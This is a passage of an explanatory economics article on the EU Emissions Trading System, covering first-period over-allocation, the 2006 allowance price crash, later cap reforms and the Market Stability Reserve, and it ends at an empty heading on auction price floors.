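The surplus shrank after 2005. Slides by Anderson, Di Maria and Convery list allowances and verified emissions for each year, which imply surpluses of 82 million allowances in 2005, 36 million in 2006 and 27 million in 2007, or 146 million in all. Kettner and colleagues find a higher average of 69 million a year, or 3.2 percent of allowances. They count a different set of installations, including those in Romania, which joined the scheme in 2007, and this may explain part of the difference.

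Anderson and his co-authors wanted to settle a disagreement about abatement. In 2008, Kettner and colleagues had argued that carbon prices were too low to encourage much investment or make companies produce less. They thought companies had mostly run existing equipment better, which could not cut emissions much. Ellerman and Buchner were more optimistic about such small changes. They noted that abatement in American trading schemes had always exceeded expectations, because forecasters think of large machines and overlook the adjustments plant managers make.

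The final version of the study is Anderson and Di Maria (2011), *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*. It avoids the baselines that firms had submitted to get allowances. In the 2009 version described in the slides, the researchers took official emissions statistics for 25 countries, going back as far as 1990, and selected the categories that best matched the industries in the scheme. They then modelled each country's emissions in a given year using:

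- its emissions in the previous year
- activity in manufacturing and in electricity generation
- electricity prices
- rainfall and the need for heating and cooling
- a constant for each country, to capture lasting differences between them.

The researchers used the model's predictions for 2005, 2006 and 2007 to estimate business-as-usual emissions, after adjusting for the imperfect match between the statistics and the scheme. For Austria in 2005, the statistical figure was 35.6 million tonnes and the model predicted 35.2 million. Austria's verified emissions were 94 percent of the statistical figure, so the researchers scaled the prediction down to 33.0 million. Austrian installations had 32.4 million allowances, about 0.5 million fewer than the scaled prediction, so Austria counted as under-allocated. They emitted 33.4 million tonnes, 0.4 million more than the scaled prediction.

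Anderson and Di Maria call this last amount, the emissions above the business-as-usual estimate, "emissions inflation". They suggest that uncertainty about future policy may have caused it. A company that expected its next allocation to depend on its recent emissions would have had a reason not to reduce them.

The published results differ considerably from those in the working paper by Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), which has the same title.

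| 2005–2007, millions of allowances or tonnes | Anderson and colleagues, 2009 | Anderson and Di Maria, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation | 376 | about 280 |
| Abatement | 107 | 247 |
| Emissions inflation | 119 | about 73 |
| Net effect on emissions | 12 higher | about 174 lower |

The first three rows add up separate country results, so over-allocation in one country does not cancel under-allocation in another. The last row subtracts abatement from inflation. In 2009 the researchers concluded that the scheme had slightly raised emissions, but the published figures imply a cut of nearly 3 percent.

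Both versions are sensitive to small errors, because any overprediction by the model appears as abatement and any underprediction appears as emissions inflation. An average error of 1 percent would amount to about 60 million tonnes over three years, close to the published estimate of inflation. In the 2009 version, the researchers also tested whether the relationship between emissions and the other variables had changed once trading began, and found no statistically significant change. This made the model a more credible guide to business-as-usual emissions, but it also suggests that any effect of the scheme was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

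The two versions divide nearly the same surplus differently between over-allocation and abatement. Using the slides' total surplus of 146 million allowances, the 2009 results imply that installations received 158 million more allowances than their business-as-usual emissions. The published results imply that they received about 28 million fewer. The size of the surplus is therefore not enough to determine how much was over-allocation and how much was abatement.

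Other evidence indicates that both occurred. Lithuania issued 13.5 million allowances for 2005 to installations that had reported baseline emissions of 9.0 million tonnes. If firms exaggerated that baseline, the excess was even larger. The EU's full cap, including reserves, also looks too high. It was about 6.57 billion allowances for the three years, while verified emissions were 6.10 billion tonnes. Even if companies had avoided 300 million tonnes, the top of Buchner's range, business-as-usual emissions would have been about 170 million tonnes below the cap. However, governments did not necessarily release all of the reserves.

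The clearest evidence of abatement comes from power stations. Buchner reports that from March to October 2005 the carbon price gave electricity companies a clear incentive to burn gas instead of coal. A simulation of the European power sector estimated that this cut emissions by 54 to 99 million tonnes over 2005 and 2006. The estimate was based on fuel prices, carbon prices and the available power stations, so exaggerated baselines could not have inflated it.

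## Why the allowance price fell from 30 euros to almost nothing

Allowances cost far more in 2005 than most people had expected, which gave power companies a reason to burn gas instead of coal. Forecasts made before trading began ranged from 8 to 12 euros. Ellerman and Joskow report that the price started in that range in January 2005, climbed to 20 euros within five months and stayed at or above 20 until April 2006, with a peak above 30. On 21 April 2006, the trade newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* ran a front-page guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

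### The last week of April 2006

On Monday 24 April the spot price, the price for immediate delivery, closed at 29.20 euros. On Tuesday the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7 and 15 percent less in 2005 than their allowances covered, and the price fell by about 10 percent. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then reported surpluses too, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. On Friday 28 April the spot price closed at 13.35 euros. Ellerman and Buchner put the fall over those four days at 54 percent.

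The countries that had reported by then held only about a quarter of all allowances. Traders evidently assumed that if these countries had emitted less than expected, others probably had too.

The price swung sharply over the next two weeks. It touched 11.50 euros on 2 May, according to IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental managers. The Commission was due to publish the full figures on 15 May, but some appeared on its website by accident the Friday before, and the price dropped to 8 euros. The Independent's *Carbon trading chaos as Brussels gets numbers wrong* (2006) reported that on the day of the official release the price traded as low as just over 12 euros, then rose to 17.25 after Germany announced plans to cut its allocation.

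The price then settled close to 15 euros until late September 2006, when it began falling slowly, reaching practically zero by March 2007. Governments published the verified emissions for 2006 in April 2007, but this did not affect the price. The allowance price averaged 18.40 euros in 2005, 18.05 euros in 2006 and 0.72 euros in 2007. About 2.7 percent of the allowances expired unused when the period ended.

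News of a surplus predictably lowered the price. The price then stayed near 15 euros for months, which is harder to explain because a spare allowance would be worthless at the end of 2007.

### The price as a bet on a shortage

Companies could shift allowances between years within the period, so only the balance at the end of 2007 mattered. An exact match between allowances and emissions was extremely unlikely, so the market as a whole would end with either a surplus or a shortage.

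In a short market, a company without enough allowances would pay the 40-euro fine for each missing tonne and hand over a second-period allowance as well. An extra first-period allowance would save it both costs. In a long market, the same allowance would save it nothing. The price before the end of the period should therefore be an expected value:

price = chance of a shortage × (40 euros + price of a second-period allowance)

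Suppose a second-period allowance costs 20 euros, so that an allowance is worth 60 euros in a shortage. The 24 April price of 29.20 euros then implies about a 49 percent chance of a shortage (29.20 ÷ 60), and a price of 13.35 euros implies about 22 percent. Second-period allowances actually cost about 30 euros just before the crash, which lowers the 24 April estimate to about 42 percent. So even a price near 30 euros did not imply that traders were sure of a shortage.

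This calculation ignores abatement. It assumes that companies can insure against high emissions but can't reduce them. If they can, the price partly reflects the cost of the cuts. A price of 29 euros could then mean that a shortage was nearly certain without cuts, and that companies could avoid it with cuts costing up to 29 euros a tonne. The calculation also leaves out interest and assumes that traders want no extra return for taking risks.

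The economists Ellerman and Parsons had proposed this reading of the price in 2006. *European carbon prices and banking restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2007) explains that Ellerman and Parsons meant the chance of a shortage after companies had responded to the carbon price. The result then accounts for abatement, but it no longer shows how the cap compared with business-as-usual emissions.

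The economist Beat Hintermann developed the version without abatement in *Pricing emission permits in the absence of abatement* (2012). He subtracted nuclear power and a rainfall-based estimate of hydropower from daily electricity consumption in 20 countries to find how much electricity had to come from fossil fuels. He then used past patterns to forecast how much more of this electricity Europe would need before the end of 2007, and how far that forecast could be wrong. He compared the resulting emissions with the remaining allowances to calculate, for each day, the probability that allowances would run short.

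An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a plateau followed by a slide. Suppose that traders in mid-2006 expect the period to end with 60 million spare allowances, with a standard deviation of 80 million tonnes. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a shortage is about 23 percent, and an allowance is worth 13.60 euros. As the end approaches, there is less time for a cold winter or a jump in gas prices to use up the surplus, so the standard deviation shrinks. At 50 million tonnes, the chance of a shortage is about 12 percent and the price is 6.90 euros. At 25 million tonnes, the chance is below 1 percent and the price is about 50 cents. The expected surplus is 60 million throughout, so the price can fall almost to zero without any news of a larger surplus.

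Hintermann's formula fits the prices of 2006 and 2007 well, but two versions of it give different explanations for the crash in April 2006. In the simpler version, traders learned that power companies had about 80 to 115 million more allowances available than they had thought, which is close to the true surplus for 2005. In a more flexible version, which fits better, traders raised their estimate by only about 10 million but became much too confident, as if future emissions were only about a quarter as uncertain as past data implied. The price data can't show which of these happened. Both versions also assume a break in April 2006, so their close fit is better evidence for their account of the plateau and the slide than for their account of the crash.

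### Separating the data from the ban on banking

The price fell because the verified data showed a surplus of allowances, and the ban on banking them into 2008 made that surplus worthless.

Traders had known the cap since mid-2005, but nobody knew total emissions. Each company knew its own fuel use, and only the verified reports added up the figures for all of them. Ellerman and Joskow point out that first emissions reports have also disrupted prices elsewhere. In the American sulphur dioxide programme, allowances started at about 130 dollars, roughly half the expected price, and fell to 70 dollars in early 1996, after the first two quarterly reports. The European price fell faster. The EU published emissions only once a year, so almost half of its three-year period had passed before anyone could check expectations against data. Quarterly reports would have provided the data earlier and left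 more time to adjust.

Each government decided separately to ban banking. All except those of France and Poland had done so when the scheme began. The Commission then announced that it would subtract any banked allowances from a country's second-period total, which removed the benefit of allowing banking, and France and Poland gave up the idea. According to Alberola and Chevallier, governments also worried about having to draft their second-period plans in 2006 without knowing how many allowances companies would carry over. A large carry-over would have forced sectors outside the scheme, such as transport, to cut emissions more to meet the Kyoto target.

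The price of second-period allowances helps to separate the two causes. From September 2005, companies could buy December 2008 futures, which are contracts for delivery in that month at a price agreed in advance. Buyers of these futures received the same news in April 2006, but their allowances would remain usable for years.

| | First-period allowance | Second-period allowance | Implied chance of a first-period shortage |
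|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2006 | €29.20 | about €30 | 42% |
| 28 April 2006 | €13.35 | about €20 | 22% |
| September 2006 | about €15 | about €20 | 25% |
| March 2007 | close to zero | about €20 | close to zero |

The first-period price fell by half and later to almost nothing, while the second-period price fell by about a third and then held at around 20 euros. If banking had been possible, anyone could have bought a nearly worthless allowance in early 2007 and used it in 2008 instead of one costing 20 euros. Buyers would have competed for that profit until the two prices were nearly equal. The bad news alone would therefore have left the first-period price well above zero.

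The comparison is imperfect because banking would have added the leftover allowances to the second-period supply and lowered the second-period price too. The effect would probably have been modest, since the leftovers came to less than 2 percent of the roughly 10 billion allowances planned for 2008–2012. The second-period price also depended on how strict traders expected the next caps to be. Daskalakis, in *Temporal Restrictions on Emissions Trading*, finds that the ban on banking created risk premia in second-period futures averaging about 28 percent of their price, so the futures price of 20 euros was not purely a forecast of what allowances would cost in 2008.

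Alberola and Chevallier looked for the effect of the ban in daily price changes. In a 2007 paper, they found that official French announcements about banking helped to explain the low prices after April 2006. In the published version, *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (2009), they report the same for the Polish decision. This is weaker evidence than the futures prices, because France and Poland together had less than a fifth of the allowances and companies in the other countries already knew they could not bank theirs.

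The separation between the two periods could also push the price up while traders feared a shortage, because a company could not simply borrow from its 2008 allocation and a first-period allowance also protected it from the fine. Ellerman and Joskow think this largely explains why first-period allowances cost more than second-period ones before April 2006.

### Why the price had been so high

At the time, most explanations for the high price pointed to energy markets. Early 2005 brought a cold late winter, southern Europe had a dry summer, and gas was expensive. Analysts watched the switching price, the carbon price at which a typical gas-fired power station becomes cheaper to run than a typical coal-fired one:

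switching price = (fuel cost of gas − fuel cost of coal) ÷ (emissions from coal − emissions from gas)

A coal plant emits about 0.96 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and an efficient gas plant emits about 0.42. If fuel costs 38 euros per megawatt-hour of electricity at the gas plant and 18 at the coal plant, the switching price is (38 − 18) ÷ (0.96 − 0.42), or about 37 euros per tonne. The actual switching price was always above the allowance price, so analysts expected strong demand for allowances and thought that even 30 euros might be too low. But the switching price was calculated for typical plants, and some companies could switch at a lower carbon price.

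If fuel costs had set the allowance price, the two should have moved together. Hintermann (2010), in *Allowance price drivers in the first phase of the EU ETS*, concluded that the cost of cutting emissions did not drive the price at first, but that the market largely corrected this after April 2006. Rickels and colleagues (2007) found some connection with fuel prices and weather before the crash and almost none afterwards, which is nearly the reverse. *Carbon Price Drivers* (2011) found a stable relationship between the first-period price and its supposed causes only after allowing for the break in 2006. Expensive gas probably encouraged buyers, but the statistical evidence that it set the price is weak.

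Another explanation, from Ellerman and Joskow, is that buyers came to the market before sellers did. Western European power companies had to buy because their governments had deliberately given them fewer allowances than they needed. They also sold much of their electricity months or years in advance, and many bought allowances early to fix the carbon cost of those contracts. Companies with spare allowances were under no such pressure to trade. Many were small industrial firms with little interest in trading, and others were in eastern European countries whose registries had not opened, so they could not deliver allowances.

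Later data support this account. *Market power in emission permit markets* (Hintermann, 2015) reports that installations that had traded at least once by April 2006 accounted for only 51 percent of the allowances in the 16 countries studied. The share rose to 70 percent by April 2007 and 95 percent by April 2008. Supply increased as registries opened and the end of the period approached, because companies with a surplus realised that a low price was better than none. Meanwhile, demand fell because power companies were starting to sell electricity for 2008, for which first-period allowances were useless.

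Some buyers may have expected the price to fall. Ferrybridge, a British coal-fired power station, was short by 3.6 million allowances in 2005, but it covered all its emissions for that year with British allowances. Almost all the allowances it surrendered for 2006 were foreign. Ellerman and Joskow suggest that it used its 2006 allocation to cover 2005 and bought replacements after the price had fallen, which is consistent with the registry data but not proven by them.

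A more troubling possibility is that large power companies deliberately kept the price high. Companies that have to buy allowances normally want them to be cheap, but electricity producers could pass the carbon price on to their customers, even for allowances they had received for free. The German company RWE emitted 443 million tonnes over the three years and received 414 million free allowances. If the allowance price rose by one euro, the 29 million allowances it still needed would cost 29 million euros more. But RWE also generated 656 million megawatt-hours of electricity. Under Hintermann's central assumption, each extra euro on the allowance price adds 70 cents to the price of a megawatt-hour, which would bring RWE about 459 million euros. He finds that the ten largest electricity companies all gained from a higher carbon price, although most of them were net buyers of allowances.

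Because a motive does not prove manipulation, Hintermann also examined what the companies did. At some point, six of the ten held more allowances than they needed to cover their emissions for all three years. One innocent explanation is that they expected the price to rise, so they bought early and planned to sell at the end. But in the final months RWE, E.ON and EdF received more allowances than they transferred away, and the others sold only part of their surplus. Another is that they held extra allowances in case their emissions turned out higher than expected. Hintermann had enough data to test this for four companies. It could explain the holdings of E.ON and EdF, but RWE and Vattenfall at times held more than they would have needed in 95 percent of the forecast outcomes. He considers manipulation a likely explanation for these two, but accepts that conclusive proof will probably never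 exist.

The timing weakens this evidence, because Hintermann's test for caution begins in July 2006, after the price had halved, while he thinks manipulation is most plausible in the first year or two, when few others were trading. RWE ended the period with 11 million unused allowances, and all ten companies together with about 30 million. This is small in a market with more than 2 billion allowances a year, although it could have mattered more while most surplus holders stayed out of the market. Market concentration, by the usual measure, was also well below the level that concerns competition authorities, and it remained below the EU's threshold even when Hintermann counted only installations that had traded by April 2006.

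Hintermann's dissertation, *Pricing Carbon*, adds another possible explanation, a speculative bubble in which traders buy because they expect others to pay more. Two statistical tests were consistent with a bubble. Of these explanations, the absence of sellers has the most direct support, because the registries and trading records show who was not selling. It also makes the others more plausible, since a few large buyers or optimism among traders can move prices more easily in a thin market.

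### Did the trial period fail?

Critics can make a strong case that the scheme failed. The cap was supposed to limit emissions, but it ended up above them. The price was supposed to guide how much companies spent on avoiding a tonne of emissions, and it was wrong twice. In 2005 it reflected a scarcity that did not exist, and in 2007 it was almost zero, although it was widely expected to return to around 20 euros a tonne soon. A manager who spent 20 euros a tonne on cuts in early 2006 and kept the spare allowances for 2007 could hardly sell them. If the price was not tied to the cost of cutting emissions, as Hintermann found for the early months, there is also little reason to think that the cuts happened where they were cheapest, which is the main argument for trading.

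Consumers also paid for the mistake. Under Hintermann's central assumption, an allowance price of 25 euros adds 17.50 euros to the price of a megawatt-hour where electricity prices can move freely. Power companies collected this money even though they had received most of their allowances for free. According to The Independent, critics blamed the surplus on governments that had given in to industry lobbying.

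Cooper (2010), in *Europe's Emissions Trading System*, argues that managers notice a bill for allowances much more readily than a missed chance to sell them. Free allowances may therefore weaken the incentive to cut emissions, although in theory they do not. He was writing about 2008, but the problem may have been greater in the trial period, when far more companies had a surplus.

Ellerman and Joskow defend the trial period as a rehearsal, meant mainly to build a working system rather than to cut emissions. By that standard, much of it worked. A single European carbon price existed from the first day of trading. Five exchanges were open by June 2005, and monthly trading grew from about 10 million allowances in early 2005 to around 100 million in early 2007. Thousands of installations learned to measure their emissions and have them verified. Weeks after the crash, a Commission official named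 Zapfel argued similarly, in remarks carried by IEMA, that the first annual cycle had provided a "much better fact-based platform" for the next steps.

They also reply to the complaint about volatility. Outside the second quarter of 2006, the allowance price moved about as much as the prices of natural gas and electricity, which energy companies deal with all the time. The second-period price mattered more for long-lived investments, and it stayed fairly stable at around 20 euros. The nearly worthless first-period allowances would expire in December 2007, so they mattered little to a company planning a power station early that year.

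One advantage of the ban on banking was that any cuts companies made in 2005 and 2006 lowered Europe's total emissions, even though the cap had not required them. When a cap binds, one company's cut frees an allowance that another company uses, so total emissions stay the same. In the trial period, however, the allowances freed by early cuts expired unused with the rest of the surplus.

The defence is convincing on measurement and trading but less so on the price. One aim of the trial was a functioning carbon price, which first-period allowances did not provide for most of 2007. The modest target is also a weak excuse, because it made a non-binding cap likely from the start. But without the verified reports that made the price collapse in April 2006, governments would have had to set the next caps from the same unreliable estimates. When second-period allowances began trading for immediate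 use in 2008, they cost more than 20 euros.

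## How the EU corrected oversupply after 2007

Second-period allowances cost more than 20 euros in 2008 largely because the Commission had cut the new caps much more than the old ones. Governments had again asked for too many allowances. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), most national plans for 2008–2012 repeated the practices that had caused the trouble in the first period. But this time the Commission could check the plans against verified emissions for 2005.

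### Second-period plans and the 2005 data

In *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) added up the allowances in the plans that governments had submitted or published by late 2006. The total, including reserves for new plants, was 2,178 million allowances a year. The researchers then projected emissions for 24 combinations of fuel prices, economic growth and modelling method.

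They also had to guess how many international credits companies would use. These credits came from projects that cut emissions outside the scheme, for example at a chemical plant in China. A company could surrender a credit instead of an allowance, so each credit added to the supply like an extra allowance.

| International credits used per year | Scenarios with a surplus, no carbon price | Scenarios with a surplus, price of €20 |
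|---|---|---|
| None | 15–20% | 50% |
| 100 million | 50% | 80% |
| 200 million | 80% | nearly all |

The middle column gives the risk of what the researchers called a dead market, in which companies have spare allowances even if the carbon price doesn't lead them to cut emissions. The right-hand column shows how often a price of 20 euros would push emissions below the supply of allowances, making that price unsustainable. Neuhoff and colleagues concluded that the plans had to allocate roughly 200 million fewer allowances a year for a 20-euro price to have an even chance of lasting. They also warned that models like theirs had tended to predict emissions growth that never happened, so the true surplus could be larger.

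The Commission removed slightly more than that. For every country, it calculated a maximum in the same way:

maximum allocation = verified emissions in 2005 × expected growth × expected change in emissions per unit of output + emissions from newly covered plants

For example, if a country's installations emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005, and the Commission expected output to rise by 20 percent by 2010 and emissions per unit to fall by 15 percent, the country would get 100 × 1.20 × 0.85, or 102 million allowances a year. A baseline that firms had inflated by 8 percent would have raised the result to about 110 million. The formula still relied on two forecasts, but the Commission used one set of projections for every country, so no government could choose its own forecasts to get more allowances.

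Some of the cuts were drastic. Estonia received 12.7 million allowances a year, 47.8 percent fewer than its government had wanted, and Bulgaria's plan shrank by 37.4 percent, according to Commission press releases of May 2007 and October 2007 in the database European Sources Online. The final cap for the whole EU was 2.08 billion allowances a year. In a Commission press release of October 2007, reposted by the Romanian electricity market operator OPCOM, the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, put the total reduction at more than 10 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the first round. The Commission calculated that the approved plans would bring emissions 6.5 percent below their 2005 level. (The cap looks higher than the 2,007 million tonnes reported for 2005 only because it covered more countries and more installations.)

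Some governments challenged the formula in court. Egenhofer, Alessi and colleagues (2011) report in *The EU Emissions Trading System and Climate Policy towards 2050* that the judges ruled in favor of the governments and new plans followed, but the Commission's stricter approach survived overall.

Verified data had removed the error in the baseline, but emissions projections still depended on a forecast of economic growth. Growth over the next few years fell far short of that forecast. In their scenarios, Neuhoff and colleagues varied annual growth by 0.75 percentage points in either direction, which moved projected emissions by about 3 percent. In 2009 the EU economy shrank by more than 4 percent, and emissions in the scheme fell by more than 11 percent.

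### Banking and the surplus that built up after 2008

From 2008 on, companies could bank allowances for later periods, which the first-period rules had in effect forbidden. Spare allowances therefore no longer expired when a period ended, and their value at the end of 2012 depended on what they might sell for later. If traders expected a price of 20 euros in 2020 and wanted a return of 8 percent a year, they would pay almost 11 euros for an allowance.

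Emissions fell by 3 percent in 2008, the first year of the second period. In an announcement carried by Mondo Visione (2009), Dimas attributed part of the fall to the strong carbon price that had lasted until the downturn. The recession then cut industrial production, which reduced demand for allowances. Egenhofer and colleagues write that the second-period plans had led people to expect a price of 20 to 25 euros, and that the crisis made it fall sharply, with little prospect of a quick recovery. The price fell below 10 euros in early 2009. Although companies as a group soon had far more allowances than they needed, the price did not fall to zero, most likely because companies could bank allowances for later use.

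International credits increased the surplus. Companies used roughly a billion of them for 2008–2012, the top of the range that Neuhoff and colleagues had considered. A steelworks that surrendered a credit instead of an allowance could now save the allowance for later.

By 2013, the surplus had reached about 2 billion allowances, roughly a year's emissions. It came from a recession that hardly anyone had forecast and from credits that the rules allowed companies to import. It was not left over from the generous first-period plans, as people sometimes say, because those allowances had expired in 2007 and 2008.

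Banking therefore supports the price when demand is weak, because an unused allowance keeps some value, but it also carries any oversupply into later years. The first-period surplus drove the price of first-period allowances to almost nothing, then disappeared when the period ended. The second-period surplus lowered the price less at the time, but companies could still use it to cover later emissions. A bank of 2 billion allowances could have covered emissions of 100 million tonnes above the cap every year for twenty years from 2013.

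### A single cap from 2013

The EU had decided on its next reform before anyone knew how large the surplus would become. Since 2013, a single cap has covered all member states, replacing a total that was the sum of governments' national plans. In its 2008 proposal, the European Commission argued that caps set country by country could not guarantee the EU's climate target and were likely to make emissions cuts more expensive than necessary. A single cap also removes each government's temptation to favour its own industry at the expense of the common limit.

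The Commission set the new cap by taking the average yearly allocation for 2008–2012, assigning it to 2010, the mid-point of that period, and subtracting 1.74 percent of that average for each later year. After three reductions, the 2013 cap was a little over 5 percent below the average. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's first figure for 2013 was 1.927 billion allowances, excluding the industries that were about to join the scheme. The Commission expected these reductions to bring emissions 21 percent below their 2005 level by 2020, and set no end date for them.

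The EU also changed how it allocated allowances. Power companies in most countries had to buy all of theirs at auction. The Commission had wanted other industries to get 80 percent of their share for free in 2013 and none by 2020. According to Egenhofer and colleagues, the final law lowered the free share only to 30 percent by 2020, and industries exposed to competition from outside Europe, which made up most of the industrial sector, kept free allowances up to a benchmark. The benchmark was the average emission rate of the cleanest 10 percent of installations making the same product. A plant could therefore no longer gain allowances by overstating its past emissions.

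These reforms did little to reduce the surplus. The formula for the single cap started from the average allocation for 2008–2012, which the Commission had approved before the recession, so the cap reflected the old growth forecast. It then fell by a fixed amount each year, however many unused allowances companies had. But auctions did give the EU a new way to limit supply. A government can offer fewer allowances at its next sale, whereas taking back free allowances that a company already owns is legally and politically difficult.

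### Postponed auctions, then a permanent reserve

The EU first used this tool for backloading, in which governments held back 900 million allowances from the auctions of 2014 to 2016 and planned to sell them in 2019 and 2020. The delay made sense if the surplus would last only as long as the slump and a shortage would follow once the economy recovered.

Backloading was weak because it left the total number of allowances unchanged. Traders could bank allowances, so knowing that 900 million would come back in five years gave them less reason to pay more now. The European Parliament rejected the plan in April 2013, the price dropped below 3 euros, and Parliament accepted a revised version only later that year. For most of the next four years, an allowance cost between 4 and 9 euros.

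In the recitals of their decision, the European Parliament and Council (2015) expected the carbon market to run for more than another decade with a surplus of around 2 billion allowances or more, which would keep the carbon price from encouraging investment in cleaner technology. They therefore created the Market Stability Reserve, which began withholding allowances in January 2019. The 900 million backloaded allowances, which had been due to return to auction in 2019 and 2020, went into the reserve instead.

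### How the reserve works

The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2015/1814 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which later laws have amended several times. Every year by 1 June, the Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation at the end of the previous year:

allowances in circulation = allowances issued since 2008 and not in the reserve + international credits used − verified emissions since 2008 − allowances cancelled

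The last term covers allowances that a holder gives up voluntarily or that a government cancels when a power station closes. The count has also included aviation since 2024. The decision explicitly excludes allowances and emissions from the first period, 2005–2007.

What happens next depends on the result.

| Allowances in circulation | Effect on the next auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Governments withhold 24% of the number in circulation (12% after 2030) |
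| 833 to 1,096 million | Governments withhold everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Below 400 million | Governments add 100 million allowances from the reserve |

The target is well above zero because companies have good reasons to hold some allowances, such as covering electricity they have sold in advance.

Suppose that 1,150 million allowances are in circulation on 31 December 2027. The Commission publishes the figure by 1 June 2028, and governments auction 24 percent of that number, or 276 million, fewer allowances between 1 September 2028 and 31 August 2029. That is 23 million fewer a month. If governments would otherwise have issued 950 million over that year, and companies emit 930 million tonnes, the number in circulation falls to 894 million instead of rising to 1,170 million. Ignoring the months in between, governments would withhold another 61 million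 after the next count, which would bring the total down to 833 million if emissions equalled the supply before that cut.

At 1,096 million allowances in circulation, the two withholding rules give the same result, because 24 percent of that total is 263 million, which is also the excess over 833 million. Under the earlier rules, the full percentage applied as soon as circulation passed 833 million, so one extra allowance could decide whether governments withheld 200 million or none. The current text has a similar flaw that would take effect in 2031, when the rate is due to fall to 12 percent. Governments would then withhold about 263 million allowances if circulation were just below 1,096 million, but only 132 million if it were just above.

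S&P Global reports that lawmakers also agreed on a separate rule based on price, which automatically releases 75 million allowances if, for six months, the price stays above 2.4 times its average over the preceding two years. If that average were 70 euros, the price would have to stay above 168 euros. Under the old version, the price had to exceed three times the average, and the Commission could still decide to do nothing.

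Under a rule that lawmakers added in 2018 and tightened in 2023, any allowances above 400 million in the reserve have become permanently invalid since 2023. If the reserve in the example starts with 400 million allowances and receives another 276 million, 276 million become invalid. This means a surplus can permanently lower the total that companies may emit, whereas the reserve alone would only delay sales, as backloading did.

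### The effect on supply and price

The effect on supply is large and easy to document from the registries, without estimating business-as-usual emissions. More than 3 billion allowances have become invalid since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). That is nearly three years of emissions at recent rates, and most of the allowances became invalid on 1 January 2023. The number in circulation fell from about 1.65 billion at the end of 2018 to about 1.15 billion at the end of 2024.

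The reserve's effect on the price is harder to isolate. An allowance cost about 8 euros at the end of 2017 and about 25 euros a year later, before governments had withheld any allowances under the new rules. In between, lawmakers doubled the withholding rate from 12 to 24 percent and introduced invalidation. Traders who expected scarcity in the 2020s had reason to buy in 2018, so the timing fits the view that the reserve raised the price. But the same law made the cap fall faster from 2021, which also gave traders a reason to buy.

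The carbon price stayed low for almost a decade after the 2008 crisis, but it recovered from the pandemic within months. It fell from about 25 to about 15 euros in March 2020 as factories closed, and was back above 25 euros by the summer. A reserve that removes much of an unexpected surplus should produce this kind of recovery. However, the EU was also preparing a stricter climate target for 2030 at the time, and the recession was much shorter. The price then passed 80 euros in late 2021 and briefly 100 in early 2023, when gas was extremely expensive and power stations burned more coal. The reserve probably caused a good part of the rise from single-digit prices, but the price record alone can't show how much.

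### Criticisms of the reserve

The reserve responds slowly. A recession that begins in January 2030 first affects the count for 31 December 2030. Governments start to withhold allowances in September 2031 and finish in August 2032, by which time the economy may have recovered. A large surplus takes several more years to absorb. If the surplus starts at 2 billion allowances and emissions otherwise match supply, withholding 24 percent of it each year leaves 1,520 million after one year, 1,155 million after two and 878 million after three.

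Defenders reply that traders can estimate how many allowances governments will withhold well before it happens. Because traders can bank allowances, expected scarcity in two years supports the price today. The price jump in 2018 suggests that this works. But traders have to believe that politicians will leave the rules alone, and lawmakers changed them in 2018, 2023 and 2026.

A deeper objection is that the rule depends only on how many allowances are unused, whatever the reason. A factory leaves allowances unused whether it installs an efficient kiln or closes in a recession. The count also rises if power companies hold more allowances as insurance, perhaps because they fear a shortage. Withholding allowances would then make the shortage worse. And as coal-fired power stations close, electricity companies may need fewer allowances to cover their future sales, so a range that suited 2019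 may be too high by 2030. The decision partly accounts for this last problem by having the Commission consider lowering the thresholds as the cap falls.

This objection has a strong answer, because the Commission could respond to the cause of a surplus only if it knew business-as-usual emissions, which nobody can observe. By contrast, allowances issued and verified emissions are both on record. A rule based on them will sometimes respond to the wrong thing, but it does not depend on anyone's forecast, and companies and governments cannot easily manipulate it.

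One criticism is that the reserve makes total emissions depend on when companies use their allowances. Under an ordinary binding cap, closing a coal plant only frees allowances for others to use. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise elsewhere. Grischa Perino (2018) showed in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that invalidation changes this for a while. Each tonne a company avoids emitting today leaves one more allowance in circulation. While more than 1,096 million are in circulation, governments respond by withholding 0.24 allowances in the first year and 24 percent of the remainder in each later year, which adds up to 56 percent of the allowance after three years and 75 percent after five. If the reserve is already at its limit, the withheld part becomes permanently invalid.

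The size of this effect now depends heavily on the number of unused allowances. When there are between 833 and 1,096 million, governments withhold the excess over 833 million from auction, so each additional unused allowance means one fewer is auctioned. When there are between 400 and 833 million, an additional unused allowance doesn't change the number auctioned, and the waterbed effect again applies in full.

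Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) turned the argument around in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*. They considered a policy that governments announce now but that reduces emissions only much later. Suppose a government promises to close coal plants in 2035, which will save 10 million tonnes:

1. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper in 2035, so saving them for that year becomes less attractive.
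2. They sell or use some of the allowances they had banked, the price falls today, and emissions rise by, say, 6 million tonnes.
3. The number in circulation is now 6 million lower, so governments withhold less. Over four years at 24 percent, they withhold about 4 million fewer allowances.
4. Those 4 million allowances never become invalid, and companies eventually use them.

A policy meant to reduce emissions has therefore raised the cap on total emissions over time by 4 million tonnes. With a fixed cap, the same announcement would only have moved emissions from later years to earlier ones.

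This result occurs only if companies plan a decade ahead and the surplus is large enough for the reserve to keep withholding allowances in the meantime. If companies plan only a few years ahead, the announcement hardly changes what they do today. The problem also shrinks once fewer than 833 million allowances are in circulation, and a government can avoid it by cancelling allowances when the plants close. Still, the critics have identified a real and unintended defect, which is that the reserve rewards early cuts and can penalise the announcement of late ones.

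### A price floor at auctions

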